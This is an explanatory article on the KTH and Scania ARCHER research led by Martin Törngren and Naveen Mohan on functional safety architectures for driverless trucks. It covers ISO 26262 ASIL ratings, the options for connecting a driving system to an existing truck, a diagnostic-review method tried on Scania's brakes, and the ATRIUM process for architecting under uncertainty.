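# Martin Törngren and collaborators on safety architectures and supervisors for automated driving

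## Background: functional safety when a truck has no driver

Functional safety in a road vehicle means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in its electrical and electronic systems, such as a brake controller that freezes or a steering sensor that sends a wrong value. Car and truck makers have always been able to rely on a driver to notice that something is wrong and pull over. A vehicle that drives itself has no such person, so its designers must work out what the driver contributed to safety and provide it some other way.

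In the second half of the 2010s, a group at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm worked on this problem with the truck maker Scania. Its senior member was Martin Törngren, professor of embedded control systems at KTH since 2002. His doctoral student Naveen Mohan led most of the papers on method. The group started from an existing truck. They used the term "platform" for the vehicle's existing electronics and software, along with the sensors and actuators for functions such as braking, steering and power. They used "Autonomous Driving Intelligence" (ADI) for the computing, sensing and communication that a maker adds so that the truck can drive without a human.

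Most of the work took place in ARCHER, a project that Scania coordinated from April 2015 to December 2018 with SEK 11.6 million from the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova. Vinnova's project page, *ARCHER*, lists three doctoral projects, on architecture, safety and verification, which produced about 20 publications, two patent applications and one licentiate thesis (a Swedish degree roughly halfway to a doctorate). Mohan wrote the thesis. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (Mohan, 2018) quotes the project's goal as a reference architecture for fully automated heavy vehicles, "not assuming any operator presence" and "feasible for series production of commercial vehicles". By contrast, the well-known research prototypes of the time always had a human on hand to take over, and their builders could treat the underlying vehicle as just a tool. A manufacturer selling thousands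 of trucks has to show that the whole vehicle is safe, at a price customers will pay.

The papers came out in the order a design team would need them. *Challenges in architecting fully automated driving* (Mohan, Törngren and colleagues, 2016) compared five ways of connecting an ADI to a platform. Five of its eight authors worked at KTH and three at Scania. The contribution statements in Mohan's thesis credit him and Törngren with most of the sections, and Mohan with organising the whole. Two method papers followed in 2017. The first, *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (Mohan, Törngren and Behere), used a truck's fault documentation to find out where the truck relied on its driver. Mohan had the idea and wrote the paper, and Törngren and Sagar Behere, Mohan's co-supervisor, gave comments. The second, *ATRIUM* (Mohan, Roos, Svahn and colleagues),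 described a process for choosing an architecture while facts are missing. Mohan developed the process with Per Roos and Johan Svahn of Scania and did most of the writing, and Törngren and Behere again commented. The two patent applications name Mohan, Roos and Svahn.

The next paper, *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), describes a simpler second channel that can take over from a failing ADI. Törngren is first author, and all eight authors were at KTH. The paper appeared after the thesis, so the thesis has no contribution statement for it, and the order of names is the only guide to who did what. The last paper, *AD-EYE* (Mohan and Törngren, 2019), describes a simulation platform for trying out safety concepts early.

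Törngren's KTH profile, *Martin Törngren*, lists him as professor and director of TECoSA, a Swedish national centre for trustworthy edge computing. He still publishes on the safety of automated driving, and KTH's *Publications by Martin Törngren* includes several papers on it from 2026. In his May 2026 lecture slides, *Cyber-Physical Systems and Digitalization*, Törngren (2026) still uses the term ADI. He credits data-driven AI with narrow superhuman performance but calls it opaque and brittle, with "no real understanding". The slide containing this assessment draws on his 2021 article, so the assessment predates today's models. He also repeats a warning from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of automation" that a higher level of automation can make it harder to cope when the automation fails.

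### Automation levels and the missing fallback

Engineers usually grade driving automation from level 0 to level 5, a scale defined by the engineering society SAE International in its document J3016. Up to level 2, the driver watches the road and steps in when something goes wrong. From level 3 upward, the system performs the entire driving task while it is switched on, including watching for other road users. At level 3, a person must still be ready to take over on request. At level 4, the system provides its own fallback, but only within its operational design domain, the road, speed and weather conditions it was designed for. Level 5 has no such limit. Mohan's thesis covers levels 3 to 5 because designers cannot count on a driver to act immediately at any of them.

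When a trip cannot or should not continue, the fallback has to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a state that lowers the risk of a crash. Törngren and colleagues reject braking to a halt on the spot as a general answer, because simply stopping could be risky in places such as a tunnel or the left lane of a motorway. In the left lane, traffic from behind must brake hard or swerve around the stationary truck. A tunnel may have no shoulder to stop on, and rescuers have a harder time getting in. A truck that has just lost part of its driving intelligence may therefore have to keep sensing its surroundings, steering and braking until it reaches a safer place to stop.

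That requirement clashes with the way makers have built vehicles so far. Most existing functions are fail-safe, which means they shut down safely after a fault. An emergency braking system that detects a possible fault in itself can safely switch off because the driver is still driving. Mohan and colleagues argue that an ADI will probably have to be fail-operational instead, so that it keeps working, perhaps at reduced capability, after a fault in either the ADI or the platform. This is much harder to build because the system must identify what broke and which parts it can still use, as well as detect that something has broken. An idle truck also loses its owner money, so a design that stops at every doubtful signal would be safe but commercially useless.

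The task is still easier than in an aircraft, which must stay in the air until it can land. Törngren and colleagues point out that a road vehicle can usually reach a minimal risk condition in far less time than the whole trip would take. A backup can therefore abandon the trip to protect people, so the safety supervisor can be much simpler than the nominal channel, the full-capability part of the ADI that normally drives.

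### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, and the KTH and Scania papers use its vocabulary and follow its sequence of steps. Engineers first define the "item", which is the system or set of systems that performs a vehicle function. They then identify hazardous events, each a malfunction combined with a driving situation, and rate each event on three scales. Severity (S1 to S3) is how badly people could be hurt, exposure (E1 to E4) is how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation, and controllability (C1 to C3) is how well the driver or other people at risk could act to limit the harm, C3 being the hardest to control.

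The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Events below A get the label QM, for quality management, and need no special safety measures under the standard. For the highest severity class, S3, the scheme as Mohan reproduces it runs like this:

| Exposure | C1 (easily controlled) | C2 | C3 (hard or impossible to control) |
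|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (rare) | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 (common) | B | C | D |

The sum of the three class numbers determines the level: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

A hazard rated S3 and E4 could kill someone in a situation the truck meets all the time. If a driver can easily bring it under control, it is rated C1 and the result is ASIL B, the second-lowest level. Without a driver, nobody can control it, so the rating becomes C3 and the result is ASIL D, the highest level, even though the component and its chance of failing have not changed.

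Mohan and colleagues observed in 2016 that the industry appeared to be settling on the worst controllability rating for autonomous vehicles. That rating is not strictly required, because the definition of controllability also covers other people at risk, such as the driver of a following car, who may still brake in time. But a manufacturer that uses such reactions to claim a better rating has to justify assuming them.

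For each hazardous event rated above QM, engineers write a safety goal. In the functional safety concept, they derive requirements from these goals and assign them to parts of the architecture, using an early description of it called the preliminary architectural assumptions. Each requirement inherits the ASIL of its goal, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop the part that receives it. Mohan concludes that in driverless vehicles the ADI will unavoidably carry requirements with high ASILs. Old platform components on which the ADI relies will also inherit higher ASILs than their designers planned for, so the maker has to analyse them again before reusing them. Heavy trucks add to the difficulty because their size alone means they can do great damage, they may carry hazardous cargo, and the public expects a professional at the wheel.

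Even the best test fleets still needed human drivers to step in. Mohan cites Waymo's 2017 figure for California of 0.178 disengagements per 1,000 miles, counting each time the automation could not continue or the test driver had to take over. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2016. At Waymo's rate, that distance would bring roughly 570 million disengagements a year. Most would not have ended in a crash, and Waymo's rate is now nine years old, but the estimate explains why Mohan insists on systematic design over confidence drawn from test mileage.

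Developing a complicated component to ASIL D is expensive and sometimes impossible. ISO 26262 lets engineers avoid this through ASIL decomposition, which replaces one requirement with two redundant ones at lower levels. An ASIL D requirement can become two at ASIL B, or one at C and one at A. An ASIL C requirement can become B plus A, and an ASIL B requirement A plus A. Engineers may also keep the original level for one element and assign only QM to the other. If QM counts as zero, A as one, and so on up to D as four, the levels in every permitted split add up to the original level.

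All of these splits require the two elements to be sufficiently independent. Each must be able to fulfil the requirement alone, and a single cause must not disable both. For example, two brake controllers, each developed to ASIL B, do not together meet ASIL D if they share a power supply that can fail. Decomposition appeals to makers with legacy platforms because it can let them use a component that was not developed to ISO 26262. But much of the safety argument then depends on claims of independence, even though the elements of such platforms can be heavily interconnected. A picture in the thesis of one 2013 Scania truck's software shows about 15,000 communication links between some 1,400 functional elements.

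### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 covers random hardware faults, such as a worn-out circuit, and systematic faults introduced by engineers, such as a software bug. Its scope, as set out in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), excludes how well a system performs when everything works. A camera and its software can work exactly as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun, in which case there is no fault to analyse. Törngren and colleagues call such a shortfall a performance limitation and expect that some limitations will always remain.

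A second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses this gap. It defines safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These may lie in the specification, if its writers failed to foresee a situation, or in the performance of the sensors and algorithms. The standard applies to automation levels 1 to 5 and also covers foreseeable misuse and remote assistance. It excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. A driverless truck needs analysis under both standards because a dazzled camera can endanger a pedestrian as much as a broken one.

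When Mohan wrote his thesis, ISO 21448 was still a draft. He acknowledged a debate over whether ISO 26262 suited automated vehicles at all, and used the standard as the closest fit available.

### Standards and law in 2026

The papers used the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which applied only to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg, so for Scania's trucks it was a guideline that the researchers chose to follow. ISO has since withdrawn that edition. The second edition, from 2018, added requirements for trucks, buses, trailers and semi-trailers, according to ISO's foreword, and is still the published version. A third is in preparation, and a twelve-week ballot on the draft of its Part 8 opened on 14 October 2026. The scope of that draft, in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), expressly includes the integration of existing systems not developed to the standard, which was Scania's situation.

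The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still current, and a second edition was at the working-draft stage in July 2026 (ISO, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, 2026). Törngren's slides list the standard with two newer documents, ISO/PAS 8800:2024 on safety and artificial intelligence and ISO/TS 5083:2025 on the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems.

Binding rules are more recent. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems. UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that the driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that manufacturers will need an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product, evidence that the driving system "poses no unreasonable risk", and continuous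 monitoring once vehicles are on the road. These requirements go beyond functional safety, because a system without faults can still drive worse than a competent human. The proposal behind the new UN Regulation No. 185, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, covers goods vehicles of every weight class, including heavy trucks.

The regulation is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect within about a month, but in an AFP report carried by CTV News, an official of the responsible working party said to expect January 2027. Countries in the UN's 1958 agreement on vehicle rules will accept one another's approvals, but the United States, Canada and China adopted the same text under a 1998 agreement that doesn't require this.

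The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022 and amended them in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. The rules initially covered only small series, with a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. The draft amendment, which Europalov published, proposed lifting the limit first for automated valet parking, which is far short of the series-produced driverless truck that ARCHER set out to make possible.

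## Reusing an existing truck: where the driving system connects and what the driver used to do

A maker that adds an ADI to a truck it already builds has to decide how deeply to connect the two. Scania had less freedom here than a start-up would. According to Svahn (2019), in *Architecture and Safety for Autonomous Heavy Vehicles*, ARCHER had to keep the existing electrical architecture as the basis for trucks both with and without drivers.

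Mohan and colleagues compared five ways of making the connection, looking for the most economical one that was safe and added as little accidental complexity as possible. Accidental complexity is the computer scientist Fred Brooks's term for complexity that better design could remove, while essential complexity belongs to the task itself. Driving in traffic without a human involves a lot of essential complexity. An old truck platform adds accidental complexity because engineers have attached new functions to it over the years, and many of those functions depend on one another.

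### Three control layers and five designs

To describe the options, the group divided a truck's control functions into three layers. Each function in the lowest layer controls one actuator system, such as the brakes or the engine. The middle layer, vehicle motion control, coordinates several of those systems and typically has only sensors that measure the truck itself, such as wheel-speed sensors. The top layer, coordinated control, consists of driver-assistance functions and also has radar, cameras and satellite positioning.

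Adaptive cruise control is in the top layer. It uses radar to monitor the road ahead and sends requests to the ordinary cruise control in the middle layer, which commands the engine and brakes. When several functions send conflicting commands to the same lower function, that function has to arbitrate between them.

The group also required an ADI to use old components only through their existing interfaces and only as their designers specified, including the timing of the data. This rule limits the safety work the maker must repeat on old parts, but it also means any new sensor must belong to the ADI.

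| Case | How the ADI connects | Changes to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot driver | A robot in the driver's seat works the pedals and other controls, with no electrical connection | None |
| 2. Driver-like interface | The ADI sends electronic commands to the top layer and reaches lower layers only where a driver already could | None |
| 3. Deep interface | The ADI bypasses the top layer and commands vehicle motion control, but not single actuators | None, though the maker may disable some top-layer functions |
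| 4. Distributed ADI | Engineers can place parts of the ADI inside the platform and redefine or recalibrate old components | Wherever the ADI needs them |
| 5. Clean slate | Engineers design the whole vehicle for autonomy from the start | A new platform |

Most research prototypes of the time used a driver-like or a deep interface. The clean-slate design was mainly a limiting case, since a manufacturer starting from scratch could end up with any of the other four.

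### Why an untouched platform is harder than it looks

Leaving the platform unchanged has business advantages. The maker keeps the value of years of development, gets to market sooner and can buy the ADI from a company with more experience of automation. If the industry standardised the interfaces, suppliers could compete to sell robot drivers or ADIs with a driver-like interface. A robot driver also exposes the truck least to hackers, because it has no electrical connection to the truck.

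The difficulties start when something in the truck breaks. A human driver feels the vibration of a flat tyre and smells smoke. A robot without access to the platform's data needs its own sensors to detect such faults. An electrical interface supplies some data, but often too little, because makers have traditionally isolated related functions on subnetworks and much of the detailed information there never reaches the vehicle-wide network. Engineers could run cables from the ADI to every subnetwork they need, but the cabling would soon become impractical. Sending everything over the shared network could overload it and force a redesign. Even with the data, the ADI would need a model of how each part of the platform can fail and the symptoms of each failure.

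Mohan and colleagues conclude that a strict separation is not as simple as it looks. The maker avoids changing the platform but has to build diagnostics for it into the ADI and work around old error handling that other engineers designed for a different purpose.

The same lack of detail pushes these designs towards fail-safe behaviour, since a fail-operational ADI has to know what has failed. If the platform reports only that something is wrong, the cautious response is to stop. Existing functions such as cruise control and emergency braking make this worse by going silent when they fail, so an ADI that uses them must detect the silence and control the brakes and throttle directly. Mohan and colleagues suspect that a driver-like interface cannot support this. Although the deep interface does not reach individual actuators either, they therefore judge it the most viable of the three designs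 with an unmodified platform, but only in the short term.

In *A Functional Brake Architecture for Autonomous Heavy Commercial Vehicles*, Behere, Zhang and colleagues (2016), from the same research group, modified a truck's parking brake so that it could monitor the main brakes and take over from them. They found no single point of failure in a basic fault tree analysis, and they estimated that overall reliability would improve about tenfold. The improvement came mostly from rearranging brakes that a typical truck already has, but a maker can do this only if it is willing to change the platform.

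Deeper changes to the truck also make verification easier. The maker of a robot driver would have to prove that the robot, using the pedals and dashboard displays, is at least as skilled as an expert human, on a platform that other teams keep updating. Electronic interfaces let engineers test the ADI and the platform partly separately, but integration tests still have to cover every interaction between the ADI and the old functions. A clean-slate design is the easiest to verify, if its architects divide it so that evidence about the parts can be combined into evidence about the whole.

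A clean-slate driverless truck is also the hardest option for an established maker to afford. Truck buyers order heavily customised vehicles, and later owners have them rebuilt for other work, which supports the resale value and lets the maker charge more at the first sale. A maker that started from a clean slate would have to maintain two platforms, possibly until the last truck on the old one left service. With a distributed ADI, a maker can change one platform step by step, spread the cost over many years and keep building trucks for human drivers.

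Sharing a platform also has drawbacks. For example, removing the cab would save a great deal on every driverless truck, but the electronic control units inside it would have to move somewhere much harsher. The wiring and electrical loads would also change, and all these changes would carry over to trucks with drivers. Mohan and colleagues accept that a distributed ADI will probably increase the number of variants at first, but they still consider it the most promising long-term choice for a manufacturer that cannot start from scratch.

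### What the workshop scores can support

This comparison was based on two workshops. Mohan reports that four doctoral students, four senior academics and three people from industry took part in the first, where they chose the five perspectives for the analysis: business, functional safety, dependability, verification and realisation. These were too broad, because one design could make the platform easy to verify but the ADI hard to verify. The group therefore identified 11 narrower factors, such as platform reuse, security and upfront cost. In the second workshop, the participants scored the designs from 1 to 5 on each factor. The thesis charts only the scores for the deep interface and the distributed ADI.

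The scores record the opinions of a few people with a stake in the project, about designs on paper. Some of the factors also overlap. An unmodified platform scores well on both reuse and upfront cost, so a chart that gives every factor equal space counts much the same advantage twice. Mohan makes only a "weak claim for reliability" based on the numbers. They are useful for locating disagreements, such as whether to prefer a design that costs less now or one that costs less over time, but they cannot establish which design is safer.

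Later industrial practice is better evidence, and it mostly supports the prediction that the platform would have to change. According to Torc, which receives the trucks, Daimler Truck built redundant braking and steering into its Freightliner Cascadia for level 4 driving and intends the truck for series production. *Volvo's first commercial autonomous truck*, by Aurora, likewise calls for backup braking, steering and propulsion. Aurora develops the driving system and worked with Volvo on the truck's architecture. In Germany, the ATLAS-L4 project installed redundant brakes, steering and on-board network in its prototype, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *ATLAS L4 conclusion*.

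An unfinished platform can also restrict the use of an ADI that its developer considers ready. In May 2025 Aurora moved an observer from the back of the cab to the driver's seat of its driverless trucks in Texas, as Axios reported in *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025). The truck maker PACCAR had asked for this because of "certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform", according to Aurora's *Updating our driverless operations*. Aurora maintained that its trucks did not need the observer to operate safely and cited 2.7 million tests.

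However, the Daimler and Volvo trucks don't fully match the distributed design. In both, a separate company develops the driving system and the truck maker builds redundancy into the platform underneath it. Scania also works with an outside developer. Its parent company TRATON is providing up to $25 million to integrate PlusAI's driving software into Scania, MAN and International trucks, according to IAA Transportation's *TRATON Deepens Partnership with Plus AI for Autonomous Long-Haul Trucks* (2026). Mohan and colleagues mentioned such outsourcing in 2016 as a way for a maker to enter the market early while it built up its own expertise.

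### Ten questions about the missing driver

When a maker keeps a subsystem, its engineers have to find out what that subsystem needed a driver for. Pressing the brake pedal is an obvious example. Mohan gives a less obvious one, a fire started by a short circuit in the infotainment system. Software may detect the short circuit immediately, but without a driver, only a well-placed sensor can detect the fire. In a truck with a driver, it was sometimes reasonable for engineers to put more effort into making a fault noticeable than into preventing it.

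While designing safety concepts for level 3 and level 4 functions, the researchers met repeatedly with different subsystem experts to discuss much the same issues. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* instead proposes ten written questions that each expert can answer without an architect present. Mohan's thesis calls this method M1.

The expert starts from the subsystem's diagnostic specification, a document that makers already keep for repairs and troubleshooting, even for parts they buy from suppliers. It lists the diagnostic monitors (software checks for particular faults), the conditions that trigger them, and how the system reacts. A monitor may also store a trouble code for the workshop or light a warning lamp. Usually, a red lamp means the driver must stop at once, and a yellow lamp means the fault is serious but the truck can continue.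 The expert answers the questions for each monitor, and the answers form a subsystem report for the architects.

Questions 1 and 2 concern parts and settings that exist for the driver. The expert marks the monitors for anything a driver touches, such as the foot brake module, and specifies the electronic interface that the ADI will use instead. For example, a network message requesting a certain braking torque might replace a press of the pedal. The expert also considers whether the subsystem could switch to its fail-safe mode faster, since this would no longer disturb a driver.

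Questions 5 and 6 cover the driver's role in detecting failures and inspecting the truck. If a driver would notice a failure from a noise or a jerk, the expert identifies the data the ADI needs to detect it. Safety checks that drivers do themselves also need electronic replacements. A tyre pressure check, for example, could require a short drive before the mission starts.

Questions 3, 4 and 7 are about what can deal with a failure. Some failures, such as a lost power supply, need a response from the whole vehicle. The expert looks for a backup within the subsystem for a yellow-lamp fault, such as a second brake circuit, and for another subsystem that can do part of the job for a red-lamp fault, as the parking brake can for the main brakes. The expert also identifies which other subsystems the failure affects, both when the monitor detects it and when it does not.

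The remaining questions apply the findings to design. In question 8 the expert identifies the minimum configuration suitable for automation, since an ADI can control an automated gearbox more easily than a manual one. The answer to question 9 gives requirements the ADI must meet if the maker uses the subsystem. For question 10 the expert checks field records to find out how often each failure happens.

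### Seven hundred brake checks at Scania

The researchers tried the method on a hard case, Scania's service brakes, which are the friction brakes that do most of a truck's stopping. Scania buys the electronic braking subsystem complete from a supplier and was likely to reuse it whole in any automated truck. The subsystem controls compressed air to a pressure module at each wheel, runs the anti-lock and stability functions, and determines when the truck's other brakes, such as the engine brake, may act.

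The supplier's diagnostic spreadsheet listed more than 700 checks, one per row, and about 210 trouble codes. Several checks could set the same code, and others set none, because the codes are meant to help a mechanic find the part to replace, not necessarily to diagnose the exact fault. The researchers narrowed down the rows by hand, in stages.

| Checks remaining | Rule for the cut |
|---|---|
| Over 700 | None: all checks in the specification |
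| About 500 | Set aside checks that report faults elsewhere in the truck, such as missing network messages |
| About 330 | Remove checks that light only a yellow lamp |
| 60 | Remove foot brake checks, and trailer checks unless the fault directly affects the tractor's capacity; count checks repeated at each wheel once |

Existing start-up tests could detect about 20 of the final 60 trouble codes without modification. The other 40 indicated failures that the brake subsystem could not handle internally, and the researchers used each one to write requirements for the ADI. The first cut was temporary, since the ADI would still need information about faults elsewhere. The researchers decided that reporting to the ADI that a function was unavailable mattered more than reporting the exact cause.

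The brakes already had an electronic interface for braking requests, so the ADI did not need a new one. The researchers also considered adding a small software component to the brake control unit as a gateway to the ADI, so that trucks with drivers would keep working as before.

One check, however, depended on how the driver reacts. If the brake subsystem registers normal braking but the truck is not slowing enough, the driver presses the pedal harder, and the software treats the steadily rising request as a sign that braking is too weak. An ADI that did not respond like a driver could make this check useless, even if the brakes were unchanged. The researchers therefore drafted a requirement for the ADI to estimate speed and position from the surroundings alone, without the platform's sensors, before requesting braking. It could then detect weak braking as a driver does.

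### How much the 40 requirements can support

The yellow-lamp rule removed about 170 checks and is the least well supported of the cuts. The researchers used lamp colour when they lacked the detailed expertise to judge a check directly. They found that yellow-lamp checks warned of possible later failures, so they reasoned that the truck could run these checks at start-up or before switching to automated driving. This assumes that the truck can refuse a mission until it passes the tests, and that a fault appearing after departure can wait until the end of the drive, which may be hours away on a long-haul route.

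The colour of a lamp is an instruction to a driver, and its designers may have chosen yellow because they expected a driver to notice if the problem got worse. Question 5 includes a check for this influence. Sorting by lamp colour before answering it can bring back the reliance on a driver that the method is supposed to find. It would be safer to have a brake expert review the 170 checks individually.

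No such expert applied the method in this study. Because of scheduling conflicts, architects responsible for the brakes and vehicle dynamics applied it instead, which *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* considers sufficient for evaluating the method. Mohan's thesis later refers to interpretations by "Domain Experts from the industry" without mentioning the substitution. The architects clearly had relevant knowledge, but the main organisational benefit claimed for the method is that many experts can work in parallel without an architect, and a trial conducted by architects could not test this.

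The trial was also narrow. The researchers began with the brake variant that was easiest to automate and left the others for later. They excluded trailer faults, which would need further analysis for a driverless truck pulling a trailer. The engineers who reviewed the report found it useful, but the study had no comparison group and no second team to check whether it would arrive at the same 40. The researchers left using field data to estimate how often the failures occur for future work.

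Brakes are a favourable test in one respect, because makers document them unusually well. The researchers contrast them with headlights, whose control unit in an ordinary truck may have a lower ASIL and less carefully designed monitors. If an ADI's cameras depend on the headlights at night, that unit becomes critical, but the expert has a poorer document to work from.

Even a good diagnostic specification lists only the faults that somebody wrote a check for. A failure that engineers left entirely to the driver to see, hear or smell may not be in the spreadsheet. Question 6 can help identify some of these failures through the safety checks that drivers perform. For the rest, a maker would need another source, such as interviews with experienced drivers or a hazard analysis that does not start from the existing monitors.

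## Choosing an architecture while facts are missing: the ATRIUM process

Once the subsystem reports are in, architects know what each old part of the truck left to the driver. They must decide which parts to keep, which to back up and what to add, often before anyone has run road tests or a supplier has final data. In an example from Mohan's thesis, the safety argument relies on a side camera and a radar that watch the same area. Tests then show that water spray in some markets makes the camera useless 40% of the time. During that time only the radar works, so the system lacks the redundancy that the safety argument assumes. Engineers could move the camera, but the new position might disrupt the software that classifies objects, and a longer cable might cause errors. They could fit a wiper instead, but it would need power, control logic and another control unit that meets an ASIL.

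ISO 26262 offers little help with these early decisions. It bases the functional safety concept on preliminary architectural assumptions, which must come from outside the standard, but it does not define what they should contain. When Mohan searched Google Scholar for the exact phrase, he found only about 40 papers. Some described the architecture as a set of functions, others described it as software or hardware parts, and one included the space for installing them. None of the papers he studied explained how the architecture was derived. He therefore proposed his own definition, in which the document also records the reasons and assumptions behind each design decision.

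### The failed attempt with ATAM

The group first tried the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), an established method that software architects use to judge how well a design balances qualities such as performance and ease of modification. They added safety to these qualities and applied the method to an automated driving function at Scania.

The attempt failed. The participants thought ATAM took too much extra work compared with their usual practice, in which experts discussed a design until they agreed. ATAM also required a style of documentation that Scania's modelling language did not support. To reconstruct the architecture in that style, the group would have needed many experts from many subsystems, who were difficult to bring together. Mohan suspects that safety was another cause, because nobody could trade it away and it affected large parts of the platform.

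Nobody reviewed the failure in detail, so these explanations are the participants' impressions. Other engineers had used an ATAM-based method successfully on an automotive integration problem, which suggests that the fit with Scania's documents and routines mattered at least as much as the method. The group concluded that it needed a lighter method that started from existing parts and kept track of what the architects did not yet know.

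### One pass through the process

Mohan, Roos and Svahn called their replacement ATRIUM, for "ArchiTectural RefInement using Uncertainty Management". It separates information into two domains. The "perceived certain" domain contains known facts and the assumptions that architects have agreed to treat as facts for now. The "uncertain" domain contains everything that may still change. Architects work mainly in the first domain, while subsystem experts and safety engineers work in the second.

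One pass, or iteration, goes as follows:

1. The architects list the elements that the driving function depends on, such as sensors, control units and software functions, and the ways in which an element can fail.
2. They pair each element with each failure mode. ATRIUM's term for such a pair is a component failure alternative.
3. For each pair, they set a design goal, which is the behaviour they want from the vehicle after that failure. A goal can be a sequence of smaller goals, such as slowing down and then stopping, and the architects can reuse these for other pairs.
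4. They check whether the existing elements can achieve the goal. If not, they propose one or more design alternatives that would.
5. When they lack a fact, they send a question to an expert and write down an assumption so that they can carry on working.
6. If the expert cannot answer immediately, the question becomes a task with resources and an agreed completion date. A task still unfinished at the end of the iteration goes on a list of risks.
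7. When they have analysed every pair and no question is left open, the architects select the design alternatives to adopt and record why they rejected the others.

"Risk" here means a risk to the project, such as having to redesign a part late, although the cause is usually related to safety. The architects choose alternatives only at the end because one alternative may deal with several failures. If they chose one for each pair as they went along, they might add three new parts where one would do. A new part can also fail, so the architects must pair it with failure modes and analyse it like the old ones.

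The iteration produces a revised architecture, a list of assumptions and a list of risks. Safety engineers are meant to read the three together, since the architecture is valid only if the assumptions hold. ATRIUM does not prescribe how to choose between alternatives, so each company can use its own method. Mohan's thesis leaves developing suitable metrics to future work.

### Ten seconds without a camera

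*ATRIUM* uses the example of a level 3 truck that loses its forward camera and has to keep driving during a 10-second handover to the driver. At 80 km/h, the truck covers about 220 metres in that time. The paper considers four ways to manage without the camera, each of which depends on different conditions.

| Remedy | How it can help | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Precise GPS | Locates the truck within its lane | An accurate lane map and a satellite signal, which tunnels block |
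| Side radars | Measure the distance to barriers or vehicles alongside | Something suitable beside the truck to measure against |
| Following another vehicle | Gives the truck a path to copy | A vehicle ahead that stays in the lane and drives sensibly |
| Maps with lidar | Match laser measurements of the surroundings to a stored map | An up-to-date map and a lidar that lasts as long as the truck needs it |

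Following another vehicle may need the least new equipment if the truck already has a forward radar, but it doesn't work on an empty road. Lidar doesn't need traffic, but it would be expensive to add only to cover the handover. Mohan mentions that a maker might also have to accept a scanning lidar with moving parts, which fell short of the required lifetime, because lidars without moving parts were not yet mature at the time. Precise GPS can't detect a car braking ahead, so the truck would still need another sensor to avoid a collision.

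The architects therefore cannot rank the four remedies without knowing more about the roads, the other sensors and the prices. They may also avoid the problem by narrowing the operational design domain. For example, if the maker allows automated driving only on mapped motorways without tunnels, precise GPS becomes a much stronger candidate. ATRIUM requires the architects to record that restriction as an assumption, so that anyone who later wants to allow tunnels can find out what depends on it.

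### What happens when an assumption is wrong

The architects link each question to the assumption they made in place of an answer, each assumption to the failure pairs they analysed with it, each pair to its design alternatives, and the alternatives to the final selection. Anyone can therefore trace a part of the architecture back to the assumptions behind it.

For example, if driver studies showed that some people need 15 seconds for the handover instead of 10, the truck would have to cover about 330 metres without its camera. The architects would mark the 10-second assumption as invalid, which would return every pair linked to it to the "unprocessed" state. These pairs would include the camera failure and any other failure after which the truck has to drive until the driver is ready. The architects would then check whether the earlier remedies still worked over the longer distance, and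 the iteration could not end until they had dealt with every reopened pair.

They would also keep the invalid assumption on file, add the new one and link it to the original question. According to Mohan, the resulting record satisfies ISO 26262's requirements for managing changes at this level of detail, because it contains the analysis, the decision and the reasons for it.

Even with the links, a late change takes some work. Whenever the architects add an assumption, they have to review all the pairs they have already processed in case it affects one that had no link to the old assumption. The architects can also trace only what somebody has written down. If everyone on the team takes for granted that a camera works in the rain, no one questions it and the records contain nothing to reopen.

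### Eighty possible failures on a highway

The published study applied ATRIUM to a level 3 highway driving function at Scania. The aim was to protect the existing architecture against single failures. The architects considered about 25 elements and three failure modes, which gave about 80 pairs. Only nine of these needed design changes, and five of the nine had more than one possible solution. For the other 70 or so, the architects judged that the existing design was good enough under their assumptions.

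The architects needed several kinds of minimal risk condition for the truck to reach after a failure, depending on factors such as its speed, its position on the road and whether the driver could take over. In one degraded behaviour, the truck first slowed down and widened its gaps to other vehicles, then stopped in its lane. At level 3, the first stage can give the driver extra time to respond. A driverless truck has nobody in the cab who might take over and make the stop unnecessary, so the same behaviour would be harder to justify there.

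*ATRIUM* illustrates redundancy with a gateway, a control unit that passes messages between a vehicle's subnetworks. If the gateway fails, messages from a working radar on one subnetwork may not reach working brakes on another. Backup radar or brakes would not help, but a second route for the messages would, and it could protect several functions at once.

The architects raised about 40 questions. Experts resolved 25 during the study, and 10 became tasks. About 30% of the answers overturned an assumption the architects had made. The architects asked only when they knew they were unsure, so this is not an error rate for all their assumptions. It is still the most persuasive figure in the study, because a team that relied on consensus could have built those mistakes into the design without recording which parts they affected.

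ATRIUM considers only single failures. Analyzing every combination of two failures by hand would be impractical, since 80 pairs give more than 3,000 combinations. Many of these are extremely unlikely if the two failures are independent, but a team that examines one element at a time can miss a shared cause, such as a lost power supply, unless it treats that cause as an element too. ATRIUM also starts from failures, so it gives architects no systematic way to find performance limitations.

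### Did ATRIUM lead to a better design?

The researchers compared ATRIUM's results with those of a control group of architects who worked on the same function without it. The 2017 paper *ATRIUM* describes the two sets of results as comparable except in documentation and traceability, where ATRIUM's were better. In the thesis a year later, however, Mohan writes that experts judged ATRIUM's results to be "of better quality" than the control group's.

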